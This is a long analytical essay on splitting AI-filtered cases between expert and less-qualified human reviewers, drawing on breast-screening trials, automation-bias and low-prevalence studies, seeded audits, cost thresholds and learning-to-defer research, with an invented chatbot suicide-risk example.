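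Companies may sell automated reading before that evidence is available. Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* advertises automated reporting of unremarkable scans. It claims that more than half of Germany's national screening uses Vara's products and that Vara's AI is the only one certified for independent reading. Radiologists can still read the scans where the software is used, as they did in PRAIM. At least one of PRAIM's authors works at Vara, so the company has an interest in the results. Vara also updated its AI models three times during the study, so the figures cover several versions, which may not include the one a hospital would buy today.

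Some other medical services already let software close cases. In Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme, automated grading clears photographs that show no disease. In England, software can discharge patients whose skin lesions it considers harmless, under conditions set by NICE, the body that advises the NHS on new treatments and technologies. Other products report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

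The consequences of a missed case differ between these services. A person with diabetes returns for another eye photograph, so the programme can check again while the disease is often still treatable. A doctor usually orders a chest X-ray because of a symptom and can question a normal result. But someone discharged from a skin clinic may have no further appointment, so a missed melanoma may be found only if the patient notices a change and goes back to a GP. A miss rate that is acceptable for eye photographs could therefore be too high for skin lesions.

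### Nurses and call handlers

None of these designs gives the remaining cases to less-qualified people. NHS 111, the English telephone service for urgent medical problems, comes closer. Call handlers without clinical training ask scripted questions, and decision software uses the answers to recommend anything from self-care to an ambulance. As with a standing protocol, experts have made most of the decisions in advance. The handler must still interpret what callers say, for example by deciding whether "a bit tight" counts as chest pain.

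Clinicians added to such a service can cancel unnecessary ambulances if they take over calls that the software rates as urgent. To reduce under-triage, they would have to reassess calls that ended in advice to stay at home, including those where the caller was satisfied. A service that adds clinicians only for calls rated urgent could therefore become cheaper and more accurate overall without finding any more of its missed cases.

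Sahu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *OccuTriage*, test software that decides whether a patient sees a nurse or a doctor. The cases come from Heales Medical, an English company that assesses whether employees are fit for work and what support they need. When an employer refers an employee, OccuTriage reads the referral form and any attached medical records. Six AI agents each look for one reason to involve a doctor: substance abuse, a safety-critical job, a disciplinary dispute, a mental health condition, an infectious disease or an accident that the law requires employers to report. The patient sees a doctor if any agent recommends one, and otherwise sees a nurse.

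In 2,589 past cases, the software sent 3.1% of patients (about 80) to a nurse when they needed a doctor, compared with 9.0% (about 230) for human experts. Although any one agent could call for a doctor, the software sent patients to doctors unnecessarily about as often as the experts did (14.9% versus 15.0%). The software used small language models, and much stronger ones now exist, so a newer version would probably do better.

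These percentages are shares of all patients, so calculating sensitivity would also require knowing how many of the 2,589 needed a doctor. Sahu and colleagues measure both the software and the experts against a judgement of what level of care each patient needed, but they do not explain who made that judgement. Three of the five authors work for Heales Medical.

The study also did not track what happened when the 80 patients saw a nurse. An occupational health nurse is a qualified clinician who may recognise that a patient needs a doctor and refer them. The arrangement would be very safe if nurses caught 70 of the 80, but not if they caught ten. OccuTriage shows that software can sort cases between two professions about as well as people do, but an organisation that wants to use a lower tier also needs to know how often the staff in that tier correct the software's mistakes.

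### What each design saves

In MASAI, one radiologist read each of the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, and these readings found six cancers. At 50 scans an hour, the reading would take about 610 hours. With no reader, the programme would save that time but miss the six cancers, unless they were found some other way.

If a less-trained reader worked at the same speed for half the salary but recognised half as many cancers, the programme would pay half as much and find three cancers, so the cost per cancer found would stay the same. Less-experienced readers also tend to raise more false alarms, according to research that Lång and colleagues cite. Vejborg estimates that examining one recalled woman takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings. By that estimate, roughly 300 to 500 extra recalls, or 1–2% of the women in this group, would cancel out the salary savings.

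The example of the invented reader might be too pessimistic, since the right training could bring someone without a medical degree close to a radiologist's performance. But neither MASAI nor the Danish programme can show whether it would, because both kept experienced radiologists for the low-risk scans. An organisation that cites them to support a cheaper lower tier is relying on evidence about a different design.

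### Most missed cases never reach a registry

Missed cases are unusually easy to identify in breast screening. A cancer that readers overlook will often grow until the woman or her doctor notices it and a hospital confirms the diagnosis. Sweden records the diagnosis in a cancer registry, and researchers can match it to the original scan. Researchers in the MASAI trial could therefore count cancers that both the software and the radiologist had missed.

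Few other systems that use filters have anything comparable. A clinic might check whether patients whose messages it didn't escalate were later admitted to hospital, but it could miss those who went to a different hospital or recovered without a diagnosis. A chatbot company usually won't learn that a user attempted suicide after it closed their conversation. If the company counted only the incidents it heard about, it could conclude that its filter was safer than it is.

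Rare outcomes also require very large trials. The MASAI trial needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, which occurred in 1.76 of every 1,000 women in the double-reading group. In the invented example, the filter missed 0.05 serious conversations per 1,000. To rule out a 20% increase in these misses, a trial would need roughly 3.5 million conversations, 35 times the number of women in MASAI. A large chatbot company could collect that many quickly, but it would also have to find out which were serious.

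Even in breast screening, it takes years to learn the effects of less review. The MASAI trial enrolled its last participant in December 2022, and its results on interval cancers were published in January 2026. In February 2026, more than four years after the Danish region began having only one reader review each low-risk scan, Vejborg still listed interval-cancer data as the next step.

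## Can less-qualified reviewers catch what the filter missed?

In the invented example, the lower tier recognises half of the serious conversations it receives. A company might get such a figure from a training exercise in which staff read an even mix of serious and harmless conversations. The same staff would probably do worse on the conversations the filter did not escalate, because serious cases are very rare there. The filter has also already treated those cases as harmless, and people may find them hard to recognise too.

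### People overlook what they seldom see

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how well people find targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular work of 14 breast radiologists at a US hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer at about 1% of scans. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half of the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

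The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, since in the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in a study. But many of the cancers were clearly visible to someone expecting them. Of the 15 missed at work, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight.

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them apart from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in how much evidence people demand, but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets apart. It also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. More qualified reviewers may catch more targets to begin with, but their qualifications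 don't seem to protect them from this effect.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they were right, which rarely happens at work. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals are more likely to publish striking results.

Nearly all of this research uses images, so it may not apply to how people read messages. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on sorting items into categories in which the opposite happened. As one category became rare, people who received no feedback broadened it to include milder examples. A moderator who almost never sees a real threat might similarly start to report rude messages as threats. That would catch more of the missed cases but send many more false alarms to the experts.

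Serious conversations are also far rarer in the remainder than targets were in most experiments, where typically 2–5% of images contained one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the invented example, serious conversations make up 0.005% of the remainder, a thirtieth of 0.15%.

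The filter creates much of this rarity. Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if software removed half of all mammograms from the radiologists' queue, the share of the remaining scans with cancer would only double, from about 0.4% to 0.8%. The filter in the invented example is much more selective, and serious conversations are roughly 900 times as common in the experts' queue as in the remainder. The least-trained readers therefore get the queue where it is hardest to stay alert. Attention matters as well as knowledge. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public and attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

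### A low score is also advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

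| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the AI was right | Scans rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, though they still got over half of the scans wrong. Testing reviewers only on cases that the software handled correctly would therefore make experience seem to hardly matter.

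The radiologists did not rate the scans without advice, so some of the 12 may just have been harder to read. The AI was also simulated, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. It was wrong on 30% of the later scans, which should have given the radiologists some reason to doubt it. People who almost never see a system make a mistake might defer to it even more.

A newer experiment did test readers without AI, including on cancers the software had missed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 sets of mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI program. Fourteen of the cases were cancers the program had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking also showed that readers fixed their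 gaze slightly less often on these cases when they had the AI.

Every reader used the AI in the second round, so deference may not explain the whole drop. In that round readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women the AI had wrongly flagged, which suggests they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. The test also contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers call it a pilot study and advise caution in interpreting it.

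In one small experiment, an AI's mistakes swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones, although the mistakes were false alarms rather than missed disease. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When inexperienced readers read scans that the software had wrongly flagged, they called the scan clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with the AI's marks. Very experienced readers called the scan clear in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

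Other research shows that AI support improves radiologists' performance. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that AI raised radiologists' accuracy and directed their attention to suspicious areas. A July 2026 study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, found that AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. These findings seem to favour having less specialised reviewers check the cases the filter does not escalate.

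These results don't conflict with Taib's. Software can improve a reader's average performance because it is right about most cases. But the filter got all 50 serious conversations in the remainder wrong, so doing better on other cases doesn't help the people in those 50. If deference reduced the lower tier's 50% catch rate in the same proportion as in Taib's experiment, staff would catch about 27%, or about 14 of the 50.

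Hiding the score from staff may not be enough. If they know that their queue contains only messages the filter did not escalate, they can infer that each one is probably harmless. A clinic could weaken that inference by mixing in some unmarked escalated messages, which a nurse would also handle as usual.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Suppose the lower tier recognises only 10% of the conversations the filter missed, or 5 of the 50. The whole system then catches 86% of serious cases, compared with 85.5% if nobody reads the remainder. The staff still spend 16,300 hours reading, or about 3,300 hours for each case they catch.

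Staff could be bad at catching what the filter missed even if they had scored 50% in a fair test. Suppose that in half of the 1,000 serious conversations the user plainly states an intention to die, and in the other half the signs are veiled, such as the user asking who would look after a dog. The filter misses 1% of the plain conversations and 9% of the veiled ones, while staff miss 10% of the plain and 90% of the veiled.

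| | Plain | Veiled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious conversations | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the filter | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Then caught by the lower tier, on average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

These readers catch 18% of the conversations the filter missed, because nine in ten of those are veiled. They would catch 50% of an even mix of plain and veiled conversations.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a general formula for this problem. It concerns AI models that write software and others that check it, but it also works for a filter and a reader:

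share of serious cases missed by both = filter's miss rate × reader's miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how far the filter and the reviewers tend to miss the same cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, the covariance would be zero, and both would miss 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of the serious cases in the example. They actually both miss 41 of the 1,000, or 4.1%, so the covariance is 1.6 percentage points.

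Ghanem also proposes a ratio that an organisation could measure. In a triage system, it would be the reader's miss rate on cases the filter missed, divided by the reader's miss rate on serious cases chosen without regard to the filter. Here that is 82% ÷ 50%, or about 1.6. A ratio of 1 means the mistakes are unrelated. A ratio below 1 is possible if the reader is especially good where the filter is weak, perhaps from being able to see a patient's history or phone her.

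A study of ovarian ultrasound suggests that non-expert doctors and AI make some of the same mistakes. *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of AI models and 66 doctors on images of growths from 2,660 patients. The AI and the non-expert doctors disagreed about 19% of cases. Given how often each was wrong, they would have disagreed about roughly 30% if their mistakes had been unrelated. One likely reason for the overlap is that the doctors had only the images, without the patient's history or symptoms.

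Cases that are hard for people are not always hard for software. When doctors were unsure about a case, their accuracy dropped sharply, but the AI's dropped only a little. In *Errors in visual search*, people seemed to miss clearly visible targets almost by chance, but missed faint ones more consistently. Another reader therefore has a good chance of catching a clearly visible target that the first reader missed, but a poorer chance of catching a faint one.

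People can find serious cases that software has missed. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a program in eastern Taiwan, where trained non-specialists photographed the mouths of 602 people. The program marked 68 lesions as high-risk, and specialists agreed about 12 of them. Among the rest of the 4,283 usable images, the specialists found four more high-risk lesions. The program had not detected two of these and had put the other two in lower-risk categories. Some were near the edge of the photograph, had little contrast or looked borderline.

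The specialists found these lesions even though they could see the program's output. Deferring to the program may still have led them to overlook others, and because the researchers did not biopsy everyone, a lesion missed by both the program and the specialists would not appear in the results. Three board-certified oral and maxillofacial specialists examined every image. Their success supports having people read the cases the program does not escalate, but it doesn't show that the non-specialists who took the photographs would have found the same four lesions.

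### Disagreement as a reason to escalate

Christiansen and colleagues used their ultrasound data to simulate a different kind of triage, in which the AI and a non-expert each judge a case and an expert decides only if the two disagree. They compared this with current practice, in which a non-expert refers a patient to an expert if the growth looks malignant or the diagnosis is uncertain.

| Design | Cancers identified | Benign growths identified | Examinations per patient |
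|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert alone | 78.7% | 77.3% | 1 |
| Current practice | 73.8% | 87.9% | 1.52 |
| AI and non-expert, expert settles disagreements | 85.8% | 85.1% | 1.19 |
| AI alone | 84.9% | 87.3% | 1 |

Referring cases to experts when the AI and a non-expert disagreed reduced expert referrals by 63% and identified more cancers than current practice did. But the AI alone identified only slightly fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, so adding two tiers of doctors improved little on the software. Part of the reason is that the AI and the non-experts made some of the same mistakes, and no expert sees a cancer that both call benign. The combined system missed 14.2% of cancers, but would have missed about 8.5% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

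The study did not test a system that escalates cases by the AI's score alone, so it doesn't show which trigger is better. In principle, disagreement has an important advantage because a second judgement can expose a mistake the software is confident about, whereas a score can show only that the software is unsure. The tired patient's message might score very low and still worry someone who knows she has just changed her tablets.

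That advantage requires someone to judge every case, and the rarer serious cases are, the more cases experts must review to find one. About 41% of the growths in the ultrasound study were malignant, so a disagreement had a good chance of concerning a cancer. In the invented example, if the lower tier raised a false alarm on just 1% of harmless conversations, it would send the experts about 9,800 of these along with the 25 serious ones it recognises. About one in 390 of the conversations it sent would then be serious, compared with one in 22 in the filter's own queue. If the lower tier recognised only five serious conversations, the proportion would fall to about one in 2,000.

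Disagreement is therefore a better trigger when cases are few and serious ones fairly common, as in a specialist clinic. A large chatbot company would need a cheaper second opinion for most conversations, such as another model. But two models may miss the same problems, and Ghanem cites research finding that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. A second model may also be least reliable at judging potential harm, which matters most. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of clinical AI decisions with clinicians' ratings and found that the two differed most on how much harm a decision could do.

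Chen and colleagues also used disagreement among raters to save experts' time. Three people with clinical backgrounds rated each decision in a sample, and senior physicians settled only the decisions where the ratings differed widely. A clinic could do the same with some of the messages its filter did not escalate, as long as the readers judge each message separately.

### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

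An organisation can measure how well someone reviews the cases the filter did not escalate, rather than infer their competence from a job title. The most direct way is to seed the person's queue with cases that need escalation and count how many they escalate. The organisation should also count false alarms, because someone who escalates every message would catch every seeded case.

Airports already test screeners by projecting images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Screeners who find one of these threats learn immediately that it was fictitious, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. Evans and colleagues suggest that their method of inserting scans could become a routine audit for radiologists. They gave each inserted scan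 a fictitious name and history, and told radiologists about the test only if they tried to report an abnormality. No radiologist reported noticing that a scan didn't belong.

Seeding may also make people better at the job. In one of Becker's experiments, students searched for a rare letter among similar shapes. They found 68% of the targets in ordinary sessions and 76% in sessions with extra seeded targets. The gain seems to come from the impression that targets are more common. Epping and Caplin (2026) found a similar effect among people who label medical images online, reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. The labellers missed fewer abnormal blood cells when the practice images they got feedback on contained a balanced mix of normal and abnormal cells, even though abnormal cells remained uncommon in the real work.

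The benefit of seeding is limited. Becker's students got no better at finding one of two letters they were looking for when the seeded targets were always the other. A clinic that seeds only messages about chest pain should not expect its staff to become more alert to drug reactions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram.

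The choice of seeded cases matters as much as their number. If a company took them only from conversations the filter escalated, staff could score well on cases they would never receive. The company should also include serious cases the filter is known to have missed, drawn from complaints, incident reports and earlier audits. Comparing staff results on the two sets would give Ghanem's ratio.

One seeded case a day would be enough to change the work, because a full-time reader in the lower tier would see a serious-looking conversation daily instead of once every eight weeks. Measuring each reader's catch rate would take longer. After a month, a reader who had caught 10 of 20 seeded cases could have a true catch rate from roughly 30% to 70%. After a year of about 220 cases, the margin would be around seven percentage points either way. Until then, a manager could judge the team as a whole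 but should be slow to rank its members.

Readers should record their judgement before they see the filter's, though they may still change it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then saw an AI's assessment. Some changed their ratings because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but others did so because they trusted it more than themselves. A clinic could escalate any message that a reader first judged serious, even if the reader later changed their mind.

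The test should allow the same time per case as the real job. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much the opportunity to check can matter, although its reviewer was an AI model. The model searched short financial briefs for planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines in the original accounts. It caught no errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People also need time to read back through a conversation, but extra time alone may not help them catch rare problems. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to make people respond more slowly, which did not increase the number of rare targets they found.

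Finally, readers need the authority to send a case to an expert without having to explain exactly what is wrong. Chen and colleagues tested how an AI system responded to feedback after making a clinical error. Just telling it to reconsider resolved 25% of the errors, while a specific correction with clinical reasons resolved 74%. An assistant who feels uneasy about a message may only be able to ask for it to be reconsidered, so sending it to a nurse brings in someone who can give a specific correction.

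### What a licence adds

Professionally qualified reviewers can still miss a machine's mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which a filing cited court cases that did not exist. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial judge noticed, though both were fully qualified to check the citations. The trial court's order relied on those cases, and a higher court later set it aside.

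Differences between qualified people can also be modest. In the ultrasound study, experts with a median of 17 years' experience missed 17.6% of cancers, and non-experts with a median of five years missed 21.3%. But the non-experts were all certified physicians who practised ultrasound, so the gap between a nurse and an assistant without clinical training could be much larger. A clinic could measure that gap by giving both the same seeded messages. If the nurse caught 60% and the assistant 55%, the clinic would have little reason to pay for a nurse to do the first reading. If the assistant caught only 15%, relying on an assistant would be risky.

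Unlike a test, a licence gives the reviewer a professional duty and something to lose, and it is evidence of broad training. That breadth matters because an organisation can seed a test only with the kinds of case it already knows about. An assistant who has practised on 200 known misses may recognise similar ones more reliably than a nurse. But if the filter also misses a kind of illness that nobody at the clinic thought to include, the nurse is more likely to have learned about it.

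## Where should the line between the tiers be drawn?

A nurse may be better than an assistant at recognising every kind of serious message, and a clinic may still be right to give most messages to the assistant. The nurse's time costs more, and most messages are harmless. Escalating a case is worth the money when

p × L × (experts' catch rate − lower tier's catch rate) > extra cost of an expert

where p is the chance that the case is serious and L is the loss, in money, if it is missed.

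Suppose L is $100,000. As before, experts recognise 90% of serious cases and the lower tier 50%. An expert's review costs $20 more, or about eight minutes at $150 an hour. Giving a serious case to an expert saves $40,000 on average. If a case has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being serious, the expected saving is $20, which equals the extra cost. The line therefore falls at 1 in 2,000, and any case more likely than that to be serious should go to an expert.

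Doctors have reasoned like this since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer published their threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* describes it as finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility. The threshold can also govern other decisions, such as whether to refer a patient "to a higher level of care", according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*

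Any threshold implies a price on a missed suicide. Many people will dislike stating that price, but writing it down lets others dispute it. If L were $1 million, the line would move to 1 in 20,000. The line also depends on the catch rates. If experts recognised only 60% of the serious cases, their advantage would shrink to ten percentage points and the line would move to 1 in 500. A company should measure both rates on cases like those the filter misses.

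### Why an average is not enough

In the invented example, about one in 19,600 conversations in the remainder was serious. Having an expert review an average conversation there would cost $20 and save about $2. Sending the whole remainder to experts would cost $19.6 million and catch 20 more serious conversations, at nearly $1 million each.

The filter has scored every conversation, and those just below its threshold are probably riskier than those with lower scores. Suppose the highest-scoring 5% of the conversations it did not escalate contain 40 of the 50 missed cases.

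| Part of the remainder | Conversations | Serious | Chance that one is serious | Expected saving from an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 5% | 48,954 | 40 | 1 in 1,224 | $33 |
| Other 95% | 930,116 | 10 | 1 in 93,012 | $0.43 |
| All | 979,070 | 50 | 1 in 19,581 | $2.04 |

The company should escalate the highest-scoring 5%. This would cost about $979,000 and catch 16 more serious conversations, a saving of $1.6 million. The whole system would catch 89.6% of serious cases instead of 88%, though the experts' queue would more than triple.

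This didn't show in the average, which combined a small group well above the line with a large group far below it. Relying on the average can also lead to too much expert review. If L were $1 million, the average conversation would be just above the new line of 1 in 20,000, and a company that looked only at the average would send everything to its experts. They would then waste time on 930,000 conversations that each had a 1 in 93,000 chance of being serious.

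The 1 in 1,224 figure is also an average. If 25 of the 40 missed cases were in the top 1% of the remainder, the chance that a case there was missed would be 1 in 392, and in the next 4% it would be 1 in 2,611, which is below the line. With thinner slices, the company can draw the line more accurately, but each slice contains fewer missed cases, so the company needs more data to estimate the rate in each one.

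Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran Vara's software on about a million past breast screening scans from Norway and counted the cancers in scans scoring below each of several thresholds. Subtracting one count from the next gives the number of cancers in each band between thresholds.

| Scans, ranked by score | Cancers | Scans per cancer |
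|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 363 | 1,401 |
| 50–70% | 369 | 551 |
| 70–80% | 306 | 332 |
| 80–90% | 501 | 203 |
| Highest 10% | 6,250 | 16 |

If a programme escalated only the highest 10% of scans, the remainder would have one cancer per 595 scans on average. The band just below the threshold, a ninth of the remainder, would have one per 203 and contain a third of the remainder's cancers. The missed cases cluster near the line, but much less than in the invented example, so an organisation has to measure the clustering in its own data. The counts include cancers that doctors found up to two years after the scan, some of which no reader could have seen at the time.

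The same arithmetic can show whether the lower tier should read a case at all. If a lower-tier reader costs 50 cents a conversation and recognises half of the serious ones, reading is worth paying for when the chance that a conversation is serious is above 1 in 100,000. For the lower-scoring 95% of the remainder, the chance is 1 in 93,000, just above that threshold. If the reader recognised only 20% of serious conversations, the threshold would rise to 1 in 40,000, and the company would do better to leave those conversations unread except for an audit sample.

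### Learning to defer

In 1970, C. K. Chow answered the related question of when a classifier should decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no decision. If declining is a fifth as bad as making a mistake, the classifier should answer only when its answer has a more than 80% chance of being right.

This version treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which makes it dangerous for rare, serious cases. A classifier that gives a conversation a 1 in 1,000 chance of being serious is 99.9% sure it is harmless, so Chow's rule would close it. The cost rule above would send it to an expert. When a vendor promises that its software escalates "uncertain" cases, a buyer should therefore ask whether that means cases near 50% or cases near the line set by the buyer's own costs.

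Chow's rule also doesn't depend on who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", which trains a model to choose whether to decide a case or hand it to a person, based on how well the two perform together. Their example is a model that is bad at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patients are better off with the model's answer.

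In its basic form, learning to defer passes a case to a person when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer et al., 2019) points out that this requires estimating both the model's error and the person's error on each case, not just their overall accuracy.

Later methods choose among several people, which is closer to having an expert tier and a lower tier. Without a limit on workload, such a method would send every case to the best person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) added daily workload limits and different costs for false alarms and missed fraud. Its software predicts how likely each analyst is to be wrong about each alert, then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once. With teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced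 the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

Alves and colleagues also warn against training the model and the handover rule together, as many methods do. Joint training makes the model specialise in the cases the rule leaves to it and become worse at the others, which it would have to decide if the experts were on holiday.

### When experts are scarce

A company may not be able to hire enough experts to review every case above the line. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) show in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that the best policy then adds a "shadow price" to each reviewer's time, which rises until the cases sent to that reviewer fit the time available. In the invented example, the $20 would rise until the experts could finish their queue.

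Wu and colleagues also show that if experts are better at everything but short of time, they should get the cases where their advantage is largest, which may not be the cases most likely to be serious. In the previous section's example, the lower tier recognised 90% of serious conversations in which the user plainly stated an intention to die, but only 10% of those with veiled signs. If experts recognise 95% of the plain ones and 85% of the veiled ones, their advantage is five percentage points for plain conversations and 75 for veiled ones. At $20 a case, the line falls at a 1 in 250 chance of being serious for plain conversations and 1 in 3,750 for veiled ones.

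A filter that ranks conversations only by risk would miss this difference. But catch rates measure only recognition, and an expert may also be better at deciding what to do next. A company that sends plain threats to lower-tier reviewers still needs someone qualified to handle the ones they recognise.

Demand for review also changes from hour to hour. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer, according to figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). The paper shows that a fixed threshold can send reviewers more posts than they can check without delays at busy times, and fewer than they could check at quiet times. Its method sends a post to a person only if the expected benefit of review outweighs the delay to other posts.

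In simulations, adjusting the threshold to the length of the queue worked much better than methods that ignored the queue. In a clinic, though, a patient's chance of reaching a nurse would then depend on how many other people had written that morning. The clinician who approves the threshold would also have to approve limits on how far it can move, however long the queue becomes.

Lykouris and Weng identify another problem with any fixed line. If people review only the posts the software sends them, it never gets the right answer for the posts it doesn't send. Their method therefore also sends some posts to reviewers mainly to improve the software's later decisions.

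### Reviewers change, and so does the right line

Most of these methods assume that reviewers' accuracy is known and stays the same. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states explicitly that its analysis needs training examples with both the correct answer and the experts' answers, and that it does not cover experts who change their behaviour or are unavailable.

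Real reviewers' accuracy can change over the course of a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy scans in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The paper introduces a method that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. It outperformed standard methods, but the experts were simulated. The method also requires knowing whether those answers were right, which a chatbot company may never learn about a conversation its reviewers closed.

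Where the line is drawn may affect reviewers' accuracy, because it changes the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, but 62% when 90% were smooth. This is the opposite of the usual finding that people miss whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row and wrongly switched to the other one.

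The participants were not experts, and they were judging galaxies rather than suicidal messages. Still, if a company lowers its threshold, its experts will see a different mix of cases, and the catch rate it used to choose the threshold may no longer apply. It should measure the rate again after the change.

### What does a score of 0.99 mean?

The cost rule needs a probability, but a filter's score may not be one, even if it lies between 0 and 1. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency, so that one in 1,000 of the cases scored 0.001 turns out to be serious. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier research showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are substantially wrong.

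*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows that technical choices that seem minor can greatly change how many answers a given threshold sends to human review. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations of instructions and output formats. The configurations were about equally accurate, matching the human coders' topic for 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions. But if every answer that scored below 0.99 went to a human reviewer, the share reviewed would range from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the configuration.

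In the default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of the answers. The unflagged answers were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers, so the threshold was separating good answers from doubtful ones. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged answers were hardly more accurate than the full set (68.7% versus 68.5%).

The likely reason is that the software took the score from a particular point in the output, which may have come before the model's final answer, so the score would not measure confidence in that answer. This fault in the procedure doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an organisation could easily make the same mistake, because overall accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

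Comparing several configurations would not have solved the problem. All eight chose the same topic for 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, but the human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of those 908. A system that escalated only disagreements between configurations would have escalated none of those 191. Some may have been the coders' mistakes, or questions that fit two topics. For example, the coders filed one MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three of the configurations filed it under social welfare.

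No reviewers took part in the experiment, so it cannot show how many mistakes people would have corrected. It also covered only one task and an older model, and a newer filter could produce a much narrower range. But any organisation that changes its model, its instructions or the way it extracts scores should check how its threshold now divides cases. The safest approach is to have qualified people read a sample from each band of scores and place the line where the measured rate of serious cases crosses 1 in 2,000.

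### The same threshold can miss more people in some groups

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits to a Boston hospital. One version did not use race as an input, yet at the same threshold it missed more of the Black and Hispanic patients whom the hospital later admitted.

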